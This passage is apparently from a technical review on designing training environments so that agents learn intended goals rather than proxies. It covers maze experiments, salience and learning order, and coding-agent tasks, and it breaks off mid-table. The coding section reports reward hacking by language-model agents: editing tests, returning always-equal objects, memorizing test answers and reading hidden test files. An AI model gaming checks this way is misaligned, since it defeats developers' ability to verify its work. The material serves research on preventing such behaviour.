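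(1 − ρ) × P_S + ρ × P_C.

P_S gives more weight to scenarios with high scores, and P_C gives more weight to those the agent has not played for a long time. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes the same mixture for the robust version, with estimated regret as the score. In the maze experiments below, ρ was 0.1 and the buffer held 4,096 scenarios.

Training on the new scenarios as well pulls the agent back toward doing well on average, which is why rare mismatches had so little effect in the first place. Suppose a share p of training comes from a regret-maximizing adversary and the rest from the plain generator. Jiang and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor an adversary can do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) of the lowest possible, for returns between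 0 and 1. At p = 0.9 the margin is 0.2, and it reaches 0 only at p = 1. The proof doesn't show that training will reach such an equilibrium.

Replay can only return to scenarios that the generator has already produced. ACCEL, the method of *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds a third step:

3. **Edit.** Make slightly altered copies of the scenarios just used for training, run the agent in the copies without training it, and keep those with high estimated regret.

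In a maze, an edit might add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting position. Once the buffer holds one maze where the agent goes the wrong way, ACCEL can generate hundreds of variations of it.

### Three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with plain domain randomization, which draws every training scenario from a fixed distribution. They built three maze games on a 13 × 13 grid and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Training ran for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in the third. They tested on 256 mazes from the generator of distinguishing scenarios.

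| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share that plain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes. In the test mazes they skilfully reached the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys, so they had learned a proxy rather than losing their skill. The share needed to prevent this can differ by a factor of ten between quite similar games. It also depends on how the agent sees the scenario. The researchers had made the dish extra conspicuous to bring out the failure.

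In each game, some regret-based methods worked at shares of distinguishing mazes where plain randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The researchers also counted how often these mazes came up in training. In every game except Keys and Chests, the adversaries used them much more often than the generator supplied them.

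ACCEL gave the best results when it used exact regrets, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes they tested, including 0.001%. Training used batches of 256 mazes with 128 steps each. If every batch from the generator contained 256 new mazes, ACCEL drew about 1.6 million of them in a cheese game, and at a 0.001% share only about 16 would have been distinguishing.

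However, every method that had to estimate the regrets failed when the share of distinguishing mazes was low enough, which would not happen with Theorem 2's idealized adversary. At very low shares, the buffer receives few distinguishing mazes to begin with. When the cheese was placed in each possible position in a single maze, some agents also missed it in a few places, though they found it almost everywhere else.

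### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than plain randomization when it had to estimate the regrets. The distinguishing mazes were the ones with 10 keys and only 3 chests, where extra keys waste time. The estimate was

highest return so far in this maze − average return of the current agent.

This works only if the agent has already done well in the maze. With just three chests, the agent was unlikely to do so by luck. Suppose the best possible return is 2.9 and an agent that collects too many keys always gets 2.5. The true regret is 0.4, but the estimate is 0, so the maze drops out of the buffer. ACCEL's edits then worsened the problem by filling the buffer with variations of mazes that had misleadingly high regret estimates.

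ACCEL succeeded in the same game when it was given exact regrets. Calculating them required checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each maze, which would be impractical for most real tasks. Researchers are still looking for better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a script that pursues the intended goal. In the corridor, a script that always goes to the address earns 1, the highest possible reward, so the agent's exact regret is 1 minus its reward. In harder tasks, a good but imperfect script still gives a lower limit on the best return, and that limit may be much higher than the agent's own record.

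### When no training scenario is distinguishing

Setting α = 0 gives the original CoinRun problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. In one of its examples, an agent is trained on labels that are always right to predict whether code is correct. "Predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the human engineer would say" are both optimal in training, and more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

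Replay doesn't help at α = 0 because the buffer never receives a distinguishing scenario. Whether ACCEL helps depends on what its edits can change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several versions, each with 12 small edits per maze:

- Some edits changed only walls and starting positions, or moved a single key or chest. They could multiply distinguishing mazes but not create the first one.
- Others could move the cheese away from the corner, but did so only with probability α. At α = 0 they never did.
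- Unrestricted edits placed the cheese at random, or chose at random whether keys or chests were scarce. These filled the buffer with distinguishing mazes even at α = 0, with exact and with estimated regrets.

The unrestricted edits worked because they could move the cheese, which was the factor that mattered. A programmer who thought to write such an edit could also have had the generator move the cheese. With ACCEL, the designer doesn't have to decide how often the cheese moves, but someone must still make it movable. Designers checking a generator for features that never vary should therefore also check what the edits can change.

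### Rare scenarios and the length of training

Training for longer also gives the agent more distinguishing scenarios. In Cheese on a Dish at α = 0.1%, plain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of plain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

In a follow-up study, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tracked how agents' behaviour changed during training in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. They placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of scenarios and in the top left corner in the rest, and varied how strongly the reward favoured short routes. Agents often learned in stages. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through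 the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. In a typical run with the cheese placed at random in 60% of scenarios, the agent spent a long time in the corner-seeking stage before switching quite suddenly. If training had stopped during that stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal, even though most of its training scenarios distinguished the cheese from the corner. When the reward depended only weakly on route length, some agents skipped the corner-seeking stage.

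The researchers explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. In their theory, an idealized learner keeps a simple policy with higher regret until it has seen about n* episodes, where

n* / ln n* = (extra complexity of the better policy) / (regret that it saves per episode).

A corner-seeking agent loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner, so the saving is α times its average loss when the cheese is elsewhere. For example, the complexity gap might be 200 and the average loss 0.5. A gap of 200 is close to the difference between the average estimates for the last two stages in 25 runs (126 and 329).

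| Share of scenarios with the cheese placed at random | Regret saved per episode | Episodes before the switch (n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | about 5,800 |
| 10% | 0.05 | about 43,000 |
| 1% | 0.005 | about 530,000 |

Making these scenarios ten times rarer delays the switch by a factor of about 12. The absolute numbers mean little, because Elliott and colleagues have not established how closely their idealized learner matches ordinary training. But the pattern suggests that halving α would at least double the training needed.

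### Choosing the share

If the generator can vary the proxy freely, the simplest choice is to draw it independently of the goal. With two doors, this makes colour and address disagree in half of all scenarios, far more than any of the maze games needed. A smaller share makes sense when scenarios where the goal and proxy disagree are hard to produce, or when the agent also needs practice with the common scenarios where they agree.

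The proxy script gives a rough minimum for α, the fraction of training scenarios that distinguish the goal from the proxy. If the script loses L on average in those scenarios, its average loss over all of training is αL. This exceeds the tolerance ε only if α is greater than ε/L. With ε = 0.02 and L = 0.5, α must be greater than 4%.

This does not exclude agents that follow the proxy only occasionally, so a cautious designer needs a larger share. An agent whose average loss in training is at most ε can lose at most ε/α on average in distinguishing scenarios. Suppose that only the shares change after training, while each of the two kinds of scenario stays the same. For β > α, the loss in use is then at most

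(β/α) × ε.

If the goal and proxy will disagree half the time in use, and the designer can accept a loss of 0.05, then α should be at least 0.5 × 0.02/0.05, or 20%. This is a worst-case figure. Agents in the maze games and CoinRun often needed less, and in CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels helped greatly.

The safest approach is to measure the threshold directly by training small agents with shares of, say, 0.1%, 1% and 10% and testing each in distinguishing scenarios. The final share should be well above the lowest one that works. During training, the designer should also log the reward from distinguishing scenarios separately, because at α = 1% complete failure in those scenarios lowers the average reward by only 0.01.

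Only scenarios that distinguish the goal from the proxy should count towards the share. Randomizing the colour of the door in 10% of corridors produces only 5% mismatches, because goal and proxy still agree in half of those corridors. The mismatches also need to vary. In another test with Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took the mazes that distinguished goal from proxy, confined the cheese to a square around the corner, and varied the size of the square. Regret-based methods sometimes still produced agents that found cheese anywhere in the maze, but plain randomization did badly at every size.

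### What oversampling costs

Situations do not have to appear in training at the same rate as in use. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of driving, where hazards can have a large weight in training however rarely they come up on the road. The downside of giving rare situations so much weight depends on the task.

Training more often on scenarios where the goal and proxy differ leaves less practice with ordinary ones. In the two cheese games, agents trained with α = 100% still did well when the cheese was in the corner or on the dish. In Keys and Chests, they did worse in ordinary mazes because they had never trained on one with few keys and many chests. Including some scenarios of each kind in training avoids this problem.

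Regret-based methods also need more computing time, because they run the agent in many scenarios without training on them. On one GPU, a run of either cheese game took about 80 minutes instead of 40, and a run of Keys and Chests took about 110 instead of 60. If the designer already knows the proxy and can produce mismatches at will, raising α in the plain generator takes less computing time. Searching for high regret is more useful when mismatches are rare and nobody knows what they look like.

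Oversampling can also remove a clue the agent should use. Suppose the green door has the address in 99% of real deliveries, and the label is unreadable in 10% of them. An agent that falls back on colour when it can't read the label gets 99% of those deliveries right. If training made colour independent of the address everywhere, the agent could only guess when the label was unreadable, and its overall success rate would fall by 4.9 percentage points. The generator can avoid this by adding mismatches only where the label is readable and leaving the colours at their natural frequencies elsewhere. Training then rewards the agent for reading the label when it can and trying the green door when it can't.

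## Why a learner may take the proxy even when the data separate the two

A statistician who fits colour and address together to 200 corridors with ten well-spread mismatches will attribute the whole effect to the address. A neural network trained on the same corridors may still go by colour. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets in which one feature indicated the right answer in 90% of examples and another did so less often. They then made the less reliable feature easier to extract by giving it larger values in the input. When those values were large enough, networks relied on it more than on the more reliable feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, and it was stronger in deeper networks. In a version with pictures, an image classifier tended to rely on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted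 the answer better. A green door likewise fills far more of an agent's view than the label on it.

Salience is how readily a given learner picks up a feature, regardless of the feature's relevance to the goal. The aliasing calculations don't include salience, because a factor's column of −1s and +1s is the same whether the factor fills the screen or occupies a single pixel.

### Which features networks learn first

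In 2018, several groups found that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, rely mainly on texture, whereas people rely on shape. Such a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin. Results on colour and shape conflict. Ritter and colleagues in 2017 and Feinman and Lake in 2018 found that convolutional networks, a common type of image model, favour shape over colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents to reach a yellow line, the agents later went to a yellow gem instead of a red line, following colour rather than shape.

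Networks also tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, guessed that training selects the simplest goal that earns the reward. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. Theory gives the commenter some support. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified network learns a misleading feature faster than the real one if the misleading feature is strong and frequent enough. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) finds that a misleading feature's influence in the first iterations grows linearly with its correlation with the answer.

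Learning one feature first can keep a network from learning others, an effect that Pezeshki and colleagues named gradient starvation in 2021. The gradient determines how the training algorithm changes each weight, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it is very small for examples the network already gets right.

Suppose a network learns from labelled corridors, and colour alone has made it 98% confident in the green door. With the usual loss function, each corridor's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong door. In a corridor where the green door is correct, this probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, so the corridor provides 1/25 as much signal for learning the address as it did at the start. In a mismatch, where the green door is wrong, the probability is 0.98. If 5% of corridors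 are mismatches, they supply 72% of the remaining signal for learning the address. If there are no mismatches, the network gets almost no signal for learning it.

### Agents trained on a coloured shape

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, studies salience in agents trained in one or two stages. An agent moves through 8 × 8 mazes towards an object, which is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The object stays the same throughout a stage, so its colour and shape are fully aliased.

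Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the twelve objects for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, one of the eight red or black ones. This gave 108 agents for the first analysis. Another 190 agents, whose mazes also contained a worthless distractor object during at least part of training, brought the total to 298.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Adding green and two new shapes made 24 objects, or 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. For most pairs, training had never rewarded choosing one object over the other. The agents still chose consistently, which explains the 90% accuracy on held-out pairs mentioned earlier.

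Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour, but which one mattered more depended on the specific shape and colour. The cross was the most salient feature and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

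Agents often retained what they had learned in the first stage after going through the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond before a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

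### How salience divides the value

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that describes an agent by ten numbers, one latent value w for each colour and shape. In the simplest version, each feature also has a fixed salience s. The agent's value for an object is the sum of s × w over the object's features, so for a red cross it is

v = s_colour × w_colour + s_shape × w_shape.

If the cross is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it before time runs out with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training raises this probability in small steps, and each step changes a latent value in proportion to the feature's salience. The model's bonus for randomness, weighted by a constant τ, stops the increase when v reaches 1/τ.

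With two latent values, the combinations that give v = 1/τ form a straight line. With ten, they form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. Each step is at right angles to this hyperplane, so training moves the latent values to the nearest point on it, called their projection.

Suppose the goal is a red cross, shape is twice as salient as colour (s_shape = 2, s_colour = 1), and both latent values start at zero. V stands for 1/τ.

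1. Each step raises w_shape twice as much as w_colour, so w_shape is always 2 × w_colour.
2. Training stops when w_colour + 2 × w_shape = V. This means 5 × w_colour = V, so w_colour = V/5 and w_shape = 2V/5.
3. Colour therefore contributes V/5 to the value of the red cross, and shape contributes 2 × 2V/5 = 4V/5.

Shape gets four fifths of the value and colour one fifth. The ratio is 4 to 1, even though shape is only twice as salient, because salience affects both how fast a feature's latent value grows and how much that latent value adds to the object's value.

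The alias matrix doesn't show how a learner that can see two identical columns will divide the credit between them. In Brown and Young's model, the reward determines the total credit, which is then divided according to salience. This agent would usually choose a blue cross over a red ring even if the designer wanted it to fetch red things, and its training reward would not reveal the mistake.

The full model replaces the separate saliences with a matrix, so that training on one feature can also change the value of another. Applying the fitted matrix to three training goals, with latent values starting at zero, gives these splits:

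| Training goal | Colour's share | Shape's share |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Black cross | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The fitted split for the red cross is about two to one. The model also correctly reproduces the reversal for the red diamond, though the agent's actual preference for red seems to have been stronger than 0.56 to 0.44.

The simple version of the model also applies when the designer varies the shape, so that the object is always red but comes in K equally common shapes. Red gains in every scenario, while each shape gains in only one in K. If a is the total contribution of one shape's scenarios, then w_colour = K × a and each shape's latent value is 2a. Setting Ka + 4a equal to V gives colour a share of K/(K + 4), which is one fifth for one shape, half for four and four fifths for sixteen. Brown and Young did not test this, but the strengthening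 of shared features in their two-stage agents is consistent with this result.

### More counterexamples for the most salient proxy

If some proxies are easier to learn than others, equal numbers of distinguishing scenarios will not protect equally well against all of them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, provide a way to estimate the difference. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. The description consists of the rule itself, measured in bits, plus the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. As in Elliott and colleagues' trade-off between regret and complexity, the learner switches to the more complicated rule after a certain number of examples:

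N = (extra bits to describe the better rule) / (bits it saves per example).

To test this, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, with the digit's colour as a misleading clue. They also ran experiments with a more complicated clue. Across all the experiments, the number of examples at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted number.

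In the corridor, an agent that follows colour is wrong in a share α of scenarios. Correcting its errors takes H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α) bits per scenario. Suppose the rule for reading the address takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the rule for following colour. With 10,000 training scenarios, α must then be at least 1.3% for the address rule to have the shorter total description, counting corrections. If the gap is 8,000 bits, α must be at least 24%. Because the required share rises faster than the gap in complexity, it makes sense to use most of the distinguishing scenarios on the easiest proxy.

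In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the proxy was the word "review" before the rating. The counterexamples were prompts with the proxy but not the target. Across three tasks with progressively harder target features, the model needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples to do well on new prompts of that kind.

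In the hardest task, a high share of counterexamples also sharply reduced the model's reward on prompts that had both the target and the proxy. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, because so few training prompts called for positive text. Training never included prompts with the target but without the proxy, and in most tasks the model did not learn to handle them properly. A designer can avoid both problems by including all four combinations of target and proxy and keeping the two answers about equally common.

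Adding more data of the same kind can push a learner toward the proxy when the intended feature predicts the reward imperfectly. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues added watermarks that revealed which source an image came from and so helped to predict noisy labels. Networks relied on the digit's shape at moderate amounts of data but switched to the watermarks when there was more. In the corridor, the address predicts the reward perfectly, so a learner gains nothing from a more complicated rule. If human raters make predictable mistakes, however, a learner could gain from a rule that takes those mistakes into account.

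### What earlier stages leave behind

Brown and Young's results suggest breaking aliases in the first stage, before the agent learns a proxy. In their fitted model, training on a red diamond gives red a value of 0.56V and the diamond 0.44V. It also lowers the cross to −0.14V, because the fitted matrix links the two shapes negatively. A red cross is then already worth 0.42V, so a second stage with a red cross as the goal adds only the remaining 0.58V. Red rises to 0.75V and the cross to only 0.25V, compared with 0.67V for the cross if the agent had trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call this blocking, after experiments in which animals learn little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward.

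People can be just as slow to notice a feature they have learned to ignore. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which participants first learned that colour was irrelevant, then went through hundreds of trials without realizing that it now revealed the answer.

Their experiment, however, is evidence against a simple rule of putting distinguishing scenarios first. They asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. A single feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone saw the same number of exceptions over five blocks of training, but the order varied. The researchers also trained a small neural network on each participant's exact sequence.

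| Order of exceptions | People who learned the rule and the exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| None at first, half of the bugs at the end | 65% | 51% |
| A quarter of the bugs in every block | 44% | 41% |
| Half of the bugs at first, none at the end | 19% | 29% |

The best order began with a block in which the simple rule and the full answer could not be told apart. In this task the simple rule is part of the full answer, so learning it first is useful. The result may not carry over to proxies that contribute nothing to the right answer, such as a rule about green doors when the task is to read an address. In the last row, which is more directly relevant to environment design, people drifted back to the simple rule when the exceptions disappeared from training. Separating the proxy from the goal early therefore gives little protection if a later stage makes them indistinguishable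 again.

In language models, earlier training can also determine which motive a model follows after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers of trading ships. In one version, the dispatchers followed an egalitarian charter, and in the other they maximized profit. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

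Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced these figures to 13% and 46%. The documents had much less influence when reinforcement learning replaced the supervised examples. With a different model that did not reason before answering, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised training but only 8% after reinforcement learning. An early advantage can therefore be large when later data fit both motives, but a few examples that separate the motives can still overcome it.

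Without such examples, a later stage may change little. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that language models took on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning largely set these positions. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers rarely changed them, because both answers in a pair usually expressed much the same values. When the researchers used pairs that differed clearly in values, this training could change the models' positions. *LEVI* (2024) describes a simpler case, in which a feature is missing from the later data and training leaves its weight unchanged, much as the blue diamond kept its value while Brown and Young's agent trained on red crosses.

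The safest plan is therefore to include scenarios that distinguish the goal from its proxies in every stage of training, including the last. A designer who starts from a trained network should also find out which features it already relies on and vary them in the new scenarios, even if they seem irrelevant to the new task.

### How much depends on the particular learner

Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two training stages. They also found that order matters less overall than the individual cases suggest. Their model predicted the more frequent outcome in 88% of clear-cut comparisons, compared with 87% for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 77% for one that considered only the last stage. An agent's history clearly matters, but these experiments provide more evidence about the effect of which goals it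 trained on than about the effect of their order.

They also trained each agent with only one random seed, which set both its starting weights and its mazes. Averaging over many similar training sequences partly makes up for this, but any single agent could be unusual. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) showed how much the seed can matter by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the yellow-line maze. When they offered 100 agents a red line or a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. When the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem, though the agents differed only in their seeds.

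The likely reason is that an agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that has learned to spot the yellow line in the green channel will also go towards a green line. The apparent preference for shape may therefore be a preference for a colour channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that shrinking the images in the original experiment had made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. A designer should judge salience from the images the agent receives.

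Some random seeds can produce agents with unusual preferences. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no reason they could identify.

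The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, can also change which feature dominates. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on images that contained both a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. On the same data, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, a standard method, relied more on the digit, while those trained with a newer optimizer called Muon relied more on the pixel. But when the pixel was bright enough, the Muon networks were better at recognizing digits without it. A designer who changes the optimizer, the network or the image resolution should therefore measure salience again, with several seeds, before deciding which proxies need the most counterexamples.

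## Designing environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by reading files, running commands and checking the results, often over many steps. Coding tasks are popular for training such agents because a program can check the work. Each task has a specification, which describes what the code should do, and tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected answers. The intended goal is to meet the specification, and the most obvious proxy for it is passing the tests the agent can see.

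### One function and two sets of tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the number of days in February for any year. Under the specification, February has 29 days if the year is divisible by 4, except in century years that are not divisible by 400. The visible tests check 2023, 2024 and 2025. An agent that pursues the proxy could store these three answers instead of implementing the rule. The designer also writes hidden tests for 1900, 2000, 2020 and 2100. The reward is 1 if the code passes every test that counts, and 0 otherwise.

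| Visible tests | Tests that count | Reward for the calendar rule | Reward for stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Visible | 1 | 1 |
| All correct | Hidden | 1 | 0 |
| One wrong (29 days in 1900) | Visible | 0 | 1 |
| One wrong (29 days in 1900) | Hidden | 1 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on the visible tests, it either fits both the intended goal and the proxy or favours the proxy. With hidden tests, the reward is correct in both scenarios.

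A wrong visible test separates the goals more reliably than a short list of correct ones. When all the visible tests are correct, an agent that only tries to pass them may still write the calendar rule, because that is an easy way to pass. But any program that passes a visible test with the wrong answer for 1900 must itself get 1900 wrong.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built tasks like this from two existing collections of coding problems. A language model either changed the expected answer in one test or added a second test that contradicted the first. The researchers told agents to put the specification first, so any pass meant the agent had broken the instructions. On tasks with one changed answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of those from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which uses short self-contained problems.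 Some agents edited the tests. Others returned an object that counts as equal to anything, or counted how often a test called the function and changed the answer accordingly. The researchers used these tasks for evaluation, and training on them would require hidden tests with the right answers.

Visible tests can also fail to capture the specification if they check features only one at a time. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check three kinds of command separately, while the hidden tests combine them in one query to test how they interact. All the agents could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was larger for larger programs. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage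 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs.

An agent that tries to make the features work together but fails would produce the same gap as one that hacks its reward, yet Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a lack of skill explains this at least as well as a wrong goal does.

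### Keeping the hidden tests correct

The two scripts that checked the corridor's reward have equivalents here. A reference solution should pass every hidden test, as it does in all of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, and a program that stores the visible answers should fail. Zhong and colleagues similarly discarded any of their altered SWE-bench tasks that the original solution or an empty one could pass. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests.

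Some conflicts between specification and tests are accidental. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a method for finding them before training. An agent writes a formal version of the specification without seeing the tests, and each reported conflict comes with either a machine-checked proof or the result of running the formal version.

Hidden tests also have to stay hidden. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, describes an agent that obtained the hidden test files and copied the expected error message into its code. Another agent found a web page that exposed both the hidden tests and the correct solution. Even when hidden tests stay secret, they may not catch every shortcut, so a designer can also use a language model to judge the agents' work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests improved the detection of reward hacking only minimally, while a language-model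 judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

### Varying what surrounds the tests

An agent could learn to meet the specification in some scenarios and to pass the visible tests in others. The factor table should therefore include anything the agent might use to distinguish between these scenarios.

| Factor | Two settings | Conditional rule to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the tests | person, model | Question only tests that a model wrote |
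| Prompt wording | "pass the tests", "report flawed tests" | Question tests only when told to |
| Test access | read-only, editable | Edit the tests whenever possible |
| File layout | tests beside the code, tests in their own folder | Trust only tests in their own folder |
| Apparent grader | test program, model that reads the code | Store answers when only a program will check |

Prompt wording can greatly change how often a model cheats. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under two loosely worded prompts. A strict prompt with instructions to stop and explain any flawed tests reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the SWE-bench version, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

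Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still cheat by storing answers or using objects that compare as equal to anything. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

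If every scenario with a wrong test used the strict prompt, an agent could earn full reward by questioning the tests only when told to. To exclude such rules, the designer can take the earlier fraction of 16 combinations of five factors and use each combination twice, once with correct visible tests and once with a wrong one. The five factors then give no clue to whether the tests are right. An agent that pursues the proxy only under a condition that depends on at most four of these factors fails in at least one of the 32 scenarios. Each scenario can serve as a template for thousands of coding problems. Using the same problems in both versions prevents their subject or difficulty from revealing which version has the wrong test.

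The designer can use the version with the wrong test less often than the other, because real tests are usually right and a good agent uses them to find its own mistakes. The wrong-test version must still have the same share in all 16 combinations.

Some of these factors, such as who wrote the tests, are hard to separate from test quality. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found that coding agents struggle to write strong tests from a specification, so tests written by a model may have more gaps than tests written by a person. Unless the designer balances coverage between model-written and human-written tests, authorship will be a clue to how much the tests miss.

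The grader needs particular care because it can change the reward itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two models as graders of medical and scientific answers. The weaker model agreed with a panel of reference models 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. Training with the weaker grader sharply raised that grader's scores, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. The stronger grader reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. A safer design varies what the agent can see of the grading and bases the actual reward on the most reliable grader throughout.

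### Eighteen harnesses out of 243

Bai and colleagues' work on harnesses is the largest direct application of experimental design to training language-model agents. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task, including the model's instructions, tools and record of past steps. In this work, a language model wrote two alternatives to the original version of each of the harness's five components.

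| Component | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | Same rules within a product description | Same rules within a story |
| Tool interface | Original names | Related names, plus dummy tools | Meaningless names, plus dummy tools |
| Observation | Raw output | Output with server details | Output with structured details of each command |
| Context management | Full history | Summary and last five turns | Summary in a file and last three turns |
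| Workflow | Free | Plan first | Plan first, check progress every three steps |

The researchers chose a set of training combinations of strength 2, meaning that for any two components, all nine pairs of versions appear equally often. The number of combinations must therefore be a multiple of nine. With five components and three versions of each, the Rao bound also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 combinations. The smallest possible number is 18, with each version appearing six times and each pair twice.

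Strength 2 does not balance three components at once. In the published list of 18, the version number of context management is always the remainder when the sum of the system prompt and observation version numbers is divided by 3. Only nine of the 27 possible combinations of the three therefore appear. An agent could use its instructions and the format of its tool output to infer how much history it will keep. Counting three-way combinations before training would reveal this pattern.

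Bai and colleagues trained two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 13,500 office-style tasks. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, for 300 steps each. Each task appeared in two harnesses, one chosen at random and the other chosen from those that differed from it in the fewest components. They mainly compared the resulting models with models trained only in the original harness. They tested all the models on three sets of new tasks, both in 18 combinations of harness components absent from training and in the harness of Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. The table gives average scores out of 100.

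| Model and algorithm | Unseen combinations: trained in one harness | Unseen combinations: trained in 18 | Claude Code: trained in one harness | Claude Code: trained in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GRPO | 31.1 | 40.9 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
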